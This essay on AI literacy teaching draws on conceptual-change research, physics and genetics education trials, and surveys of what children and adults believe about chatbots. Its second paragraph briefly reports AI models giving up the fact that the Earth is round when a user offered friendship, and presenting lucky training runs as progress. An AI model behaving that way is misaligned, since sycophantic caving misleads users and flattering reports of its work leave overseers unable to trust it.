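The AILit Framework tells teachers that AI lacks "critical thinking, context and originality", although its outputs simulate them. As a general statement about AI in 2026, the claim about originality is false. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before, and the October proofs are original in the second sense. If real originality required an idea that owes nothing to earlier ones, Sauer's own papers would hardly qualify. Calling the originality simulated doesn't help either, because a simulated proof that passes every check is a proof.

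The claim about critical thinking is closer to the truth. A model can't produce a long, correct proof without rejecting many bad steps, so it must have some ability to criticise its own work. But models gave up the claim that the Earth is round when a user offered friendship instead of evidence, and they presented lucky training runs as progress. A pupil who behaved like that would be able to think critically but would often fail to.

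## How do simplified first lessons affect what people learn later?

A teacher could accept that language models store facts, and even that they have proved new theorems, and still want to start a class of eleven-year-olds with "it only predicts the next word". Schools simplify almost everything at first. Pupils are taught that electrons circle the nucleus like planets and that one gene makes a pea green or yellow, with the expectation that someone will correct this later. Starting with a simplification is reasonable if the correction comes and pupils can take it in. For more than forty years, education researchers have studied whether they can, though with atoms, genes and the shape of the Earth rather than AI.

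### Four theories of conceptual change

A child can learn that Lima is the capital of Peru without giving up any belief, but to learn that the ground under her feet is moving, she has to revise something she already believed. Researchers call this kind of revision conceptual change, and they disagree about what changes.

In the classic account, *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), Posner, Strike and colleagues compared pupils to scientists who switch theories. They held that a pupil gives up an idea only when she is dissatisfied with it and has an alternative that she understands, finds plausible and can use to explain new things. Suppose a pupil thinks the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases. Her teacher points out a half moon in the afternoon, while the Sun is up. The Earth's shadow always points away from the Sun, so it can't be falling on that Moon, and the pupil now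 has a reason to consider another explanation. *The assimilation and accommodation of concepts in astronomy* describes a course on the Moon's phases that used this approach. Strike and Posner later conceded that their theory had treated pupils as too rational, since people also hold on to ideas out of habit or pride.

Stella Vosniadou thinks the difficulty comes from a set of underlying assumptions rather than any single idea. In *The Development of Students' Understanding of Science* (2019), she writes that children build a "framework theory" from everyday experience, which includes assumptions such as that the ground is flat and that things without support fall down. When a lesson conflicts with these assumptions, children often add the new information without giving up the old framework, and form a blend that neither the lesson nor their experience taught them. Vosniadou and Skopeliti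 (2013) argue that the framework is fairly coherent, not a collection of separate ideas.

Michelene Chi argues that the hardest misconceptions to correct are those in which people put something in the wrong category. Many pupils think of electric current as a substance that a bulb uses up. More facts about current won't help them, because they will treat each one as a fact about a substance. They first have to learn that current is a process. *An overview of conceptual change theories* places Chi and Vosniadou among the researchers who treat pupils' knowledge as something like a theory.

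Andrea diSessa thinks that this gives pupils too much credit for consistency. He argues that people have hundreds of small intuitions and use each one when it seems to fit the situation. One of these, "closer means stronger", is right about campfires and loudspeakers, but it also leads people to say that summer is hot because the Earth is nearer the Sun, although the Earth is nearest in early January. The intuition is useful, so pupils should keep it and learn where it doesn't apply. He calls the usual picture, in which a naive concept turns into an expert one, vastly oversimplified (diSessa, 2002). In *What changes in conceptual change*, diSessa and Sherin (1998) complain that earlier researchers rarely made clear what they meant by a concept.

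These theories imply different responses to a pupil who says that ChatGPT "thinks" her essay is good. If she has a theory of machine minds, her teacher needs to find the assumption behind it, but if she is only borrowing a phrase that works well for people, there may be no theory to correct. Chi's account supports the AILit Framework's basic lesson, that AI is a non-human tool, because the lesson moves chatbots out of the category of people. But reclassifying chatbots helps only if the new category fits them. Pupils who group language models with hammers and calculators will have to reclassify them again when they learn that a model can plan a rhyme or decline to answer a question about an invented name.

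### A flat Earth inside a ball

In the best-known study of blended ideas, *Mental models of the earth*, Vosniadou and Brewer (1992) interviewed 60 American children about the shape of the Earth, 20 each from the first, third and fifth grades. Almost any child will say that the Earth is round, so they also asked questions that children were unlikely to have rehearsed, such as where you would end up if you walked in a straight line for many days, whether the Earth has an edge, and whether you could fall off. The children also drew the Earth and showed where people live. Vosniadou and Brewer then checked whether a single idea of the Earth's shape could account for all of a child's answers.

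| Picture of the Earth | How it works | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | People live all over the outside | 23 |
| Hollow sphere | People live on flat ground inside a ball | 12 |
| Two Earths | A flat one to stand on and a round one in the sky | 8 |
| Flattened sphere | A ball with flat areas where people live | 4 |
| Disc or rectangle | Flat, with an edge | 2 |
| No consistent picture | | 11 |

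Only three of the first-graders had the scientific picture, compared with twelve of the fifth-graders. The hollow sphere is the most interesting mistake because children wouldn't arrive at it through observation alone. They form it after an adult tells them that the Earth is round, while they can see that the ground is flat. What the adult said was true, but it led to a new error because nobody had dealt with the assumption it contradicted. Vosniadou and Brewer concluded that children understand the Earth as a sphere only after they have reinterpreted such assumptions.

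Other psychologists doubt that most children ever had such pictures. *Is the world round or flat* describes a test in which 59 children aged six to eight and 33 adults answered multiple-choice questions and chose among three-dimensional models. Even the youngest children preferred the scientific answers. In 2007, Gavin Nobes and Georgia Panagiotaki gave 350 adults a drawing task that researchers had used with five-year-olds. Fewer than half of the adults' drawings were scientific, and 15% looked just like the children's supposedly naive ones. The adults knew that the Earth is a sphere but found the instructions confusing. Kampeza and Ravanis (2012), in *Children's understanding of the earth's shape*, describe the dispute as one between mental models and fragments, much like the dispute between Vosniadou and diSessa.

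The critics have shown that the table overstates how many children believe in hollow Earths. Their own method probably overstates how well children understand the Earth's shape, since a child can pick out a globe as the right answer without being able to say why people in Australia don't fall off. Both sides can agree that "The Earth is round" is not enough, because a child may repeat it without being able to use it.

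The same could easily happen with "It only predicts the next word". A pupil who has watched a chatbot answer hundreds of questions correctly has to reconcile the sentence with that experience. She might conclude that the program stores every possible answer, as Block's imaginary machine does, and that would be about as wrong as the hollow Earth. But this is a guess based on the theory. We can't tell from the Earth studies which blends pupils make, because children had walked on flat ground for years before anyone corrected them, and their experience of chatbots is shorter and more varied.

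### Old ideas under new ones

Even when a lesson succeeds, the earlier idea may not go away. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked what happens to naive theories after people learn the scientific ones. In the full version of the experiment, published in 2012, 150 college students judged 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. According to Scientific American, half of the statements agreed with naive intuition and half conflicted with it. For example, "The Moon goes round the Earth" is true and looks true, while "The Earth goes round the Sun" is true but looks false because the Sun appears to move.

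Students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed, in all ten subjects from astronomy to genetics. This suggests that learning had not replaced the old idea, since students should otherwise have found both statements in a pair equally easy. Unfamiliar words alone can't explain the difference, because the paired statements are very similar. Shtulman and Young's *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* gives the example of "bricks have weight" and "bubbles have weight".

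Knowing the right answer for longer doesn't do much to reduce the delay. Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington repeated the test with 104 adults who were about 20 years old and 48 who were about 65. The older group was just as accurate, but its delay on counterintuitive statements was larger, more than four decades after most of them had learned the science. Professional scientists also showed the delay.

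Potvin (2017), in *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching*, infers that teachers should "stop the war on misconceptions". If old ideas survive, the aim should be for pupils to use the better idea when it matters. He also suggests a different order of teaching for pupils who start with little background knowledge.

Most of the persistent ideas in these experiments came from children's own experience of the world, not from a teacher, so the experiments don't prove that whatever children learn first will stay with them for life, though they are often cited as proof of it. Years of watching the Sun move reinforce an idea much more than one sentence in a lesson does. Fractions, one of the ten subjects, come closest to an exception. Children learn at school that 4 is more than 3, and many later think that a quarter must be more than a third. So a school lesson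 can probably leave a lasting intuition if pupils practise it for years, as they do with whole numbers, but an AI literacy unit of a few hours is less likely to.

If the results do carry over to chatbots, they seem mainly to show that a lesson can't remove some intuitions. Something that talks fluently seems to have a mind, so pupils taught that a chatbot has none must override that intuition each time they open the app. A pupil might answer correctly on a worksheet and still react to the chatbot as if it were a friend late at night, when she isn't stopping to think.

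### The atom that physicists disagree about teaching

For the effect of simplifications that schools themselves introduce, the atom is a much better case. In 1913, Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom circles the nucleus at certain fixed distances. Its energy, in units called electronvolts, can only be

$$E_n = -\frac{13.6}{n^2}, \quad n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$$

When the electron drops from $n = 3$ to $n = 2$, the atom gives out the difference, $13.6 \times (\tfrac14 - \tfrac19) \approx 1.9$ electronvolts, as red light. Hydrogen really does shine with this red. But there are no orbits. In the theory that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926, the electron is spread out, and the probability of finding it at a distance $r$ from the nucleus is proportional to

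$$r^2 e^{-2r/a},$$

where $a$ is the radius of Bohr's smallest orbit. The most likely distance is exactly $a$, as if Bohr had been right. Yet the chance of finding the electron farther out than that is $5e^{-2}$, or about 68%. So Bohr's atom gives the right energies and a sensible size, but a false picture of what the electron is doing.

Helmut Fischler and Michael Lichtfeldt, who developed a quantum physics course for German schools, advised teachers to avoid Bohr's model because it stops pupils from learning the better one. They compared 11 classes that took their course with 14 that took a standard one. When asked why atoms are stable, 68% of the pupils in the new course mentioned the uncertainty principle, compared with 7% of the others. The researchers rated 67% of the pupils in the new course as having achieved satisfactory or complete conceptual change, compared with 2% in the standard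 one.

These differences are large, but McKagan, Perkins and Wieman (2007), in *Why we should teach the Bohr model and how to teach it*, found the evidence unconvincing. Fischler and Lichtfeldt didn't describe the standard course, so Bohr's model may have been only one of many differences. They also didn't explain how they judged whether a pupil's conceptual change was satisfactory. And they counted only one explanation of stability as correct, the one their own course taught, so we would expect a gap like this whether or not Bohr's model does any harm.

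McKagan and colleagues wanted to compare a course that included the Bohr model with one that didn't, but no one teaching modern physics at the University of Colorado would agree to leave it out. Instead, they taught the model to engineering students and checked whether most of them could move beyond it. The final exam asked students to describe a hydrogen atom, including how to think about the electron's distance from the nucleus. The question didn't mention models, so students had to decide which to use.

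| Course | Answers | Used Schrödinger's model | Used only Bohr's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2005 | 179 | 72% | 23% |
| Spring 2006 | 175 | 60% | 29% |
| Autumn 2006 and spring 2007, revised | 90 and 147 | 76–80% | 13–16% |

The autumn 2005 exam had a follow-up question that hinted at Schrödinger's model, so 60% is probably the more accurate result for the original course. That result disappointed McKagan and colleagues. They had covered the early models at the start of the course, spent about five weeks on the mathematics of waves, and then introduced Schrödinger's atom without connecting it to Bohr's. In the revised course, they kept returning to the earlier models and asking students what each one explained and where it failed. The share of students who used only Bohr's model fell by about half.

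The comparison isn't perfect, because a different professor taught the revised course and students had more time for the question. But students in the revised course did no better or worse on 23 multiple-choice questions that appeared in all four exams, so the later classes probably weren't just stronger. McKagan and colleagues also found two other courses that contrasted Bohr's atom with later models. At the end, 77% of learners in the course for German schools and 99% in the course for Greek teachers drew a quantum atom. But in German classes that taught only Schrödinger's approach, about half of the 19-year-olds still described electrons in orbits afterwards. They had met the orbits elsewhere, since many science posters show the atom as a small solar system.

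So pupils still pick up a popular simplification when teachers leave it out, and teaching it does little harm if a later lesson compares it with a better model. Even after such comparisons, many of the Colorado students could describe each model but not explain why it had replaced the previous one.

Next-token prediction could play the same role in lessons about AI as Bohr's atom does in physics. It describes the form of a language model's output exactly, and a teacher can say what it leaves out, such as post-training and whatever the model computes before it picks a token. The claim that a language model "knows nothing" is much less like Bohr's atom. Bohr's model is worth teaching because it gives correct answers about hydrogen, whereas someone who took the strong version of that claim seriously would expect a chatbot to fail at questions it nearly always gets right.

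### Peas and people

Genetics lessons usually begin with Gregor Mendel's peas. If each parent plant has one version of a gene for yellow seeds and one for green, and yellow dominates, then on average three of every four offspring will have yellow seeds. This is easy to teach and test. But it suggests that a single gene alone determines each trait, which is true of very few human traits. In 1902, the biologist W. F. R. Weldon published photographs of peas in every shade between yellow and green to show that even peas don't fall neatly into two colors.

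In 2013, Annie Jamieson and Gregory Radick, at the University of Leeds, taught 28 humanities students a short genetics course that started from Weldon's point of view. The first lecture was about heart disease. They added causes to a diagram one by one until it showed a dense web of genes, diet, stress and other factors, and then asked what "the gene for" heart disease might be. Mendel's patterns came in the seventh lecture, as a special case. On a questionnaire about how far genes determine what people are like, the students' average score fell from −3.87 to −6.75, where lower means less determinist. Among 28 biology students who took the university's ordinary course, the average hardly changed, going from −4.46 to −4.29.

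The result is appealing, but the study is weak. One group had volunteered for an unusual course, and the other was studying for a degree in biology. They had different teachers, and the ordinary course was more than three times as long. Donovan calls the conclusion "somewhat tenuous" for similar reasons in *Ending genetic essentialism through genetics education*. Radick (2020) suggests in *Making sense of Mendelian genes* that later teaching may never fully displace the idea that genes simply make traits, which goes beyond the data. Randomised trials with more than a thousand university students began in 2020, according to the University of Leeds' *Peas in a pod*.

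Brian Donovan's own experiments are much stronger, and they show that a biology lesson can change what pupils think about other people. He studies genetic essentialism, the belief that members of a race share genes that make them alike and that explain how races differ in ability and behaviour. Biology textbooks often mention that sickle cell anaemia is more common among Black Americans and cystic fibrosis among white Americans. Donovan randomly assigned 43 eighth-graders to read about such diseases with or without the information about race. Those who read about race were more likely to think that races differ in their genetic potential for intelligence, even though the text mentioned only blood and lungs. Pupils seem to have reasoned that if each race has its own disease, its members must be genetically alike, and different from everyone else in other ways too. The sample was very small,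 but Donovan found the same effect in two further randomised trials with pupils in grades seven to nine.

Teaching the complicated truth from the start can also go wrong. In an experiment by Alexandre Morin-Chassé, which Donovan describes, 965 adults read one of two texts. One didn't mention genetics. The other explained that genes and environment both influence behaviour, and that genes explain differences within populations better than differences between them. Among people without a degree in biology, the accurate, complicated text increased genetic essentialism. They presumably noticed the word "genes" and missed the rest. BSCS, the Colorado organisation where Donovan works, concludes from his team's research that pupils need the complexity but that complexity alone isn't enough.

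Teaching the complexity as an answer to the mistaken belief did work. In *Towards a More Humane Genetics Education*, Donovan, Semmens and colleagues ran three trials, with 166 pupils, 176 adults and 721 pupils. Learners first saw an invented chart of how gene variants would be distributed if races were genetically the same, then one for races with no variants in common, and then the real data, which look much more like the first chart. All three trials reduced genetic essentialism. In the largest, though, the lesson accounted for only about 4% of the variation in pupils' beliefs. Among pupils who already knew a fair amount about how genes and environment combine, one in 12 changed their mind, compared with only one in 40 among those who didn't.

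The biggest test so far is *Humane genomics education can reduce racism* (Donovan, Weindling and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 15 teachers and 1,063 pupils in six US states. About half the classes had three weeks of basic genetics, then three on human variation and the many causes of complex traits. The other half had them in the opposite order. After the first three weeks, pupils who had studied human variation believed less in genetic essentialism than those who had studied basic genetics. The researchers estimate that 14 pupils have to take the human variation lessons for one to give up the belief, or about two in a class of 30. That estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 8 to 131. The researchers found the same result after the classes swapped lessons, and again with 1,001 undergraduates who took a one-hour online lesson.

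The control group in this trial matters most for simplified lessons. The researchers had asked its teachers not to discuss racial differences during basic genetics, and three weeks of lessons on Mendelian genetics did not make pupils more essentialist. So the simple model did no detectable harm by itself. The harm in the earlier trials came from applying it to groups of people, because pupils then drew a conclusion that they were ready to draw but no one had stated.

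Donovan's research is the most relevant of these studies to AI because it measures social judgments rather than marks in physics. A pupil who learns that a chatbot knows nothing may well conclude that it can't do a skilled job or manipulate anyone, even though the lesson mentioned neither. But we can't assume the effect would be the same size for AI. Children in the United States grow up surrounded by ideas about race, and they may have no equally ready-made conclusion to draw about language models. Only experiments with descriptions of AI can show which conclusions people draw.

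### One analogy is worse than several

In 1989, Rand Spiro and colleagues described how a good analogy can hold back advanced students. Medical students often learn how muscles contract by imagining the crew of a rowing boat. Tiny projections on one kind of fibre pull on another kind, much as oars push against water. The analogy explains where the force comes from, but rowers pull together, while the projections pull at different times. It also doesn't explain why a muscle can shorten only so far. Spiro and colleagues found that students tended to reduce the muscle to what the analogy could explain, and that analogies were harder to give up the more they had helped at first.

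They recommended keeping the first analogy and adding others. A turnbuckle, a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together, shows how muscle fibres slide past each other. A woven finger trap, the toy that tightens when you pull, shows how length and width limit each other. The teacher explains which part of the muscle each analogy describes and where the analogy fails.

Spiro and colleagues based this advice on close study of medical students' mistakes. They did not run a trial in which some students learned from one analogy and others from three, so the advice is plausible, but it is not a measured effect. It fits McKagan and colleagues' results, in which comparing models seems to have helped students.

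Like the rowing boat analogy, comparing a language model to phone autocomplete teaches something true, that the model produces a probable next word and then another, but also misleads. It suggests that hardly anything happens between words, and it doesn't explain how such a system could solve a new problem. Two other analogies, the stochastic parrot and Ted Chiang's blurry copy of the internet, contradict each other about whether the model stores any information. By Spiro's standards, that is a good reason to teach both, as long as someone points out the contradiction and the class discusses it.

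### Naming the mistake

The evidence mostly suggests that teachers can mention a misconception without pupils later forgetting that it was wrong, although many teachers worry about this. A refutation text contains a common mistake, a statement that it is wrong and an explanation of what is true. One example is "Many people think that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun. This is incorrect. The Earth is closest in January. Summer comes when our half of the planet is tilted towards the Sun." An ordinary text would contain only the last sentence.

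In 2022, Noah Schroeder and Aaron Kucera combined 44 comparisons of refutation texts with other ways of learning, covering 3,869 people. They measured the difference in average test scores in units of the standard deviation,

$$g = \frac{\bar x_{\text{refutation}} - \bar x_{\text{other}}}{s},$$

and found an average of $g = 0.41$. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text does better than about 66% of the comparison group. That is a decent return for a few extra sentences. Most such tests come soon after the reading, however, so they may measure what people can recall more than what they have come to believe. Shtulman's results give us reason to expect the old idea to survive underneath.

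Donovan, Semmens and colleagues tested for backfiring over three weeks, and thought it was most likely when a complicated explanation has to replace a simple one. Stephan Lewandowsky, whose 2012 article they cite for this danger, has since become less worried. He and his co-authors wrote in *The Debunking Handbook 2020* that repeating a myth to correct it rarely strengthens it.

A refutation has to explain what the old belief explained. The AILit Framework's exercise on countering a myth is a good place to practise this, with "AI is always correct" as the myth. A pupil can show a false answer and then explain that developers have often rewarded models for guessing over admitting ignorance, which accounts for both the right answers and the wrong ones. If she writes instead that the chatbot is wrong because it knows nothing, she explains the errors but not the thousands of correct answers that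 led people to believe the myth. Nothing in the research suggests that refutation works only when the replacement is true, so a well-designed text could presumably be very effective at teaching the strong claim that models know nothing.

### When the first lesson is also the last

The Colorado engineers were sure to study Schrödinger's atom because it was on the syllabus. Most people never take another biology course after school, so Mendel's peas are all they will ever learn about heredity in a classroom. Whether a later lesson will replace a simplification matters at least as much as whether the simplification is strictly true. A rough model seems fairly safe if its replacement is already planned, especially if the teacher compares the two. A rough model that won't be replaced should be good enough for people to rely on as adults.

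AI lessons are currently closer to genetics lessons than to the Colorado course. Many pupils will probably never reach the AILit Framework's material on reinforcement learning, which would be the natural correction to "it only predicts text". Language models also change, unlike hydrogen, so what a twelve-year-old learns in 2026 about their limits may be out of date by 2034, when that pupil is twenty. Even Bergstrom and West, who regularly correct their course, have left in a claim about reasoning that they no longer hold.

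Pupils can check this lesson against a chatbot every day, an advantage they don't have with lessons about atoms. Posner and colleagues would expect a pupil to become dissatisfied with "it knows nothing" after the chatbot gives her enough correct answers. She is then left to choose her own replacement for that idea, and if it was the reason she was given for checking the chatbot's answers, she may stop checking them too.

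## What do children believe about chatbots, and what do lessons change?

A teacher who tells a class that a chatbot knows nothing assumes that the pupils think it knows something. Some do, but many people have a quite different idea of what a chatbot does, and being told that it knows nothing may not change that idea.

### Children and puzzles

In *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) asked children how AI would solve visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no school knowledge, so children's answers show what they think AI does when it can't just repeat a fact.

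The researchers began with a design session for eight children aged 7 to 14. Then 106 children in grades three to eight tried the puzzles at a university open day and wrote down whether AI could solve them, and how. Their explanations were of three kinds, which had already come up in the design session:

| Explanation | What the child thinks | Example from the design session |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | AI is clever because it is AI | It can solve them "because it knows everything" (age 9) |
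| Deductive | AI follows rules people gave it | AIs "are programmed to do so" (age 9) |
| Inductive | AI finds patterns in examples | It could solve harder ones if "given the examples beforehand" (age 14) |

Younger children often gave the inherent explanation. It became rarer with each grade and had disappeared by grade seven, when most children gave the inductive one. But only about 21 of the children were in grades seven and eight, and all of them had come to a science event. Fewer than a third of the 106 had used a chatbot. The study compared different children at each age, so it can't show that a nine-year-old who thinks AI knows everything will grow out of that belief. If the pattern holds more widely, though, it is useful to teach eight-year-olds that AI doesn't know everything, but most thirteen-year-olds already know this.

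The girl who said that AI knows everything also designed a puzzle that AI was meant to fail. It asked how you start a relationship and offered four choices: fight, get to know each other, walk away or do nothing. She explained that AI "doesn't know about relationships". She apparently held both beliefs in the same afternoon, as diSessa would expect of someone who has many small intuitions and no single theory. Her inconsistency is a reason not to take the three labels too seriously.

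Other children thought AI couldn't draw a circle out of squares, get the joke in a baseball riddle, or pick the odd one out from a zombie, a witch, a unicorn and a ghost. The 14-year-old who designed the last puzzle said it takes human experience. So some children already believe much of what the AILit Framework wants them to learn about AI's lack of emotions and context. Some also underestimate AI. Two of the eight were sure that it can't use Google, although chatbots can now search the web. Dangol and colleagues warn that existing AI lessons encourage some mistakes like this about the newest models.

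Children's beliefs also depend on the product. Dangol and colleagues describe a survey in which children aged 4 to 11 thought Amazon's talking assistant Alexa had more human-like thoughts and feelings than a Roomba vacuum cleaner. In another study, children aged 5 to 12 saw generative AI more as a tool for making things than as something with emotions. A class may therefore need a different correction for a companion app than for a homework helper.

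### Adults and databases

Teenagers mostly use chatbots to find things out. In a Pew survey of 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025, 57% used AI to search for information and 54% used it for schoolwork (Angelo, 2026, *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*). Someone who uses a chatbot like a search engine could easily conclude that it works like one, as adults often do.

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults and then published the full dataset. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the answers to a question about what a chatbot does when someone asks it something:

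| What the chatbot does | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses what words should come next, using learned patterns | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Using chatbots doesn't seem to help. Among regular users, 27% chose the next-word answer and 44% chose the database. People did a little better on how AI learns to write: 39% picked reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down the rules. About half knew that "hallucinations" are things AI makes up, and 21% thought the word meant that AI creates images in its mind. That question probably tested vocabulary as well as understanding, since a person can know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing the word for it.

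Mishra worries that people who imagine a database will trust the answers too much, because they think the chatbot is retrieving verified facts. This is a plausible interpretation, but he did not measure it. The database answer is also partly right for a chatbot that searches the web before it replies, and the poll offered no option for a system that both looks up information and generates text.

Ziv (2026) and Sam Wineburg argue in *Think Your Students Know More About AI Than You Do?* that students don't understand four things about AI, even though pupils who use chatbots all the time can seem to understand them better than their teachers do. In the pilot study that Wineburg and Ziv had described a year earlier, the amount of detail impressed students, who misjudged the answers more than they misunderstood how chatbots work. Detail is a fair sign of knowledge in a person, because most people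 find it hard to invent a lot of it on the spot. A language model can do so easily, and a pupil could know all about next-token prediction without realizing that it makes this possible.

Teachers may not be much better informed. *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (Aji, Amriani and colleagues, 2026) asked teachers to explain what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and giving an answer. Of the 130 answers analysed, 69.2% were vague, and many of these more or less restated the question. Another 21.5% described a search of the internet or a database, and 4.6% used technical terms, usually without much explanation. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, so these figures may not hold for Indonesia as a whole. The country planned to add AI and coding to its curriculum from the 2025–2026 school year, but in 2025 it had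 trained about 63,000 of its 3.9 million teachers, or 1.6%. An untrained teacher who has to explain ChatGPT will probably repeat the explanation in the teaching materials.

### Which mistakes does "it knows nothing" correct?

A nine-year-old who thinks that AI knows everything is wrong, and telling her "it knows nothing" contradicts that belief but replaces one extreme with the other. Telling her "it gets some things wrong, and it may not tell you which" would correct her just as well, and she wouldn't have to unlearn it later.

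The sentence does almost nothing to correct the adults' mistakes. The 66% of people in the poll who chose the database or the script could accept it without changing their minds, because neither a database nor a script knows anything. Someone who believes that ChatGPT looks up the exact answer can agree that it knows nothing and still trust it completely, as people trust a railway timetable. The only answer in the poll that the sentence rules out is the human writer, which 6% chose.

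"It works out a likely next word, over and over" contradicts the ideas that a chatbot is a database, a script or a human writer. So when a lesson combines this sentence with the claim that chatbots know nothing, it corrects those ideas mostly through the sentence about prediction, even though people credit the denial of knowledge. Brookings (2026), a research institute in Washington, combines the two in a tip sheet. It explains that AI predicts what comes next from patterns in data and doesn't "know" or assess facts. It adds that in one test of an OpenAI model, about a third of the answers to factual questions about people contained false information. That figure is a good reason to check a chatbot's answers, and is more useful than the denial. But the denial doesn't explain why about two-thirds of the answers contained no false information.

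### Training a small model

Students can also learn where a model's abilities come from by training one. Pope and Tedre built a browser tool for this, described in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026). A student picks some text, such as Shakespeare or children's stories, chooses a model size and watches its output improve from random characters to something like sentences within minutes.

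The screen shows the training penalty as it falls. Suppose the model predicts one character at a time and the text uses 65 different characters. Before training, the model gives each of them a probability of about 1/65, so the penalty is

$$-\ln\frac{1}{65} \approx 4.2.$$

If training lowers the penalty to 1.5, the model typically gives the right character a probability of $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22%. It does this without a database and without being given any spelling rules, which directly counters two of the most common mistakes in the Searchlight poll.

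Pope and Tedre tried the tool with 162 first-year students in an introductory computing course at a Finnish university. The course had not yet covered machine learning. The students explained in their own words how and why language models sometimes produce wrong or nonsensical text, trained models as homework, and then answered the same questions again. The researchers sorted the explanations into eight categories, which they developed from the students' answers. Some students blamed the training data, and others blamed the way the model works, for instance by saying that it predicts by chance. Other explanations included a bad prompt, a failed web search, faulty translation between English and Finnish, a lack of human intelligence, and simply "hallucinations".

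Combined mentions of web searching and translation fell from 37 to 10. Explanations based on training data rose from 20 to 62, or from 13% of students to 38%. These are large changes for one homework task, but Pope and Tedre had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of training a model from the effect of thinking about the question for a week. They also didn't test the students again months later. And the tool shows whether the chosen text is big enough for the chosen model, so some students who wrote afterwards that the training data was too small may have been repeating what they saw on the screen.

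The coding scheme also treats the belief that chatbots search the web as a misconception, which is right for a language model without a search tool. But a chatbot that does search can give a wrong answer because it found a bad web page. A student who has dropped that explanation has become worse at explaining some of the errors they will meet. If a student wrote that models make mistakes because they don't really know anything, the scheme would probably have put the answer under "lack of intelligence". That answer doesn't help predict which questions a model will get wrong, whereas an answer about training data helps at least a little.

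### Is the small model a fair guide to large ones?

The larger of the two models that Pope and Tedre describe has 4 million weights. GPT-2 XL, the 2019 model that Meng and colleagues edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, has 1.5 billion, nearly 400 times as many. A small model is still a good guide to how pretraining works, because the steps are the same. A pupil who has watched those steps will probably no longer believe that programmers wrote the rules.

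A small model trained for minutes on children's stories is a poor guide to what training can produce. It has hardly any chance to learn facts about the world, and it can't show a pupil anything like the two-step inference from Dallas to Austin or the signal for an unfamiliar name. Biologists learn a lot about human heredity from fruit flies, but they can't learn from flies whether people can read. Likewise, a pupil who watches the small model produce mock Shakespeare would be wrong to infer that ChatGPT must be producing mock facts.

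The reasons for errors differ too. The small model writes nonsense mainly because it is small and was trained briefly on little text. When a large model invents a birthday, Kalai and colleagues attribute the error partly to too little data and partly to developers rewarding guesses. The browser tool has no stage where anyone rewards an answer. A teacher could reduce the problem by having the class train two sizes of model on the same text and compare them, then explaining how much larger models can get and what developers do after pretraining.

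### Do lessons improve checking?

Pope and Tedre measured how students explain errors, not whether they catch them. A lesson could reduce overtrust by making pupils more suspicious of everything, or it could make them better at telling good output from bad. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called $d'$:

$$d' = z(\text{share of good items accepted}) - z(\text{share of poor items accepted}),$$

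where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A pupil who accepts 90% of everything has a $d'$ of zero, and so does one who accepts 10% of everything.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. The workshop explained how language models generate text, why they can be wrong and why fluent answers deserve scrutiny. Pupils then practised judging prompts and answers on topics unrelated to the later test. Two days afterwards, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who hadn't solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils didn't know that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

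| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

From these group figures, $d'$ is about 0.38 without the workshop and 0.62 with it, so the workshop pupils look both more suspicious and more discerning. But the difference in how the two groups treated good and poor prompts was not statistically significant ($p = 0.228$). The groups differed more clearly in follow-up questions, which the workshop pupils asked about twice as often. They also did modestly better on the science problems.

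This result is encouraging, with some reservations. Classes attended the workshop according to their timetables rather than by random assignment, and 27 pupils who attended were absent on the day of the test. The workshop also gave pupils practice in revising prompts and continuing a conversation, which is very close to what the test measured, so the practice may have mattered more than the explanation of how models work. Most schools say they want pupils to make a habit of checking facts against other sources, but Clerc and colleagues deliberately left this out, and a follow-up question goes to the same chatbot.

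In the same study, what pupils said about chatbots on questionnaires, including how reliable they thought the answers were, didn't consistently predict how they used one, so studies of belief may not show how pupils will behave. In an earlier study with the same kind of science problems, pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling good prompts from poor ones, so attitudes may matter a little. But a pupil who gives the right answer on a worksheet about AI might still accept whatever the chatbot writes.

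A randomised experiment from Estonia comes closer to testing the explanation by itself. In 2025 Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students accepted the wrong suggestions about 52% of the time, and reading the text made no significant difference. It did make them more likely to ignore correct suggestions. The text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without improving their ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, which is what $d'$ measures.

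*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students answering quiz questions with ChatGPT, found that in 14.6% of cases they ignored a correct suggestion and then got the question wrong. This was more common than following a wrong suggestion. The students may have been unusually independent, or ChatGPT may have been good at this particular quiz. Still, a teacher who measures success only by how little pupils trust a chatbot will miss the mistakes they make by ignoring correct suggestions.

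None of these experiments compared a group that was taught how chatbots predict text with a group that was taught the same thing and also told "it knows nothing". They therefore offer no evidence that adding this sentence improves how pupils check answers. The most promising result came from a workshop in which pupils spent part of the time finding faults in real chatbot answers.

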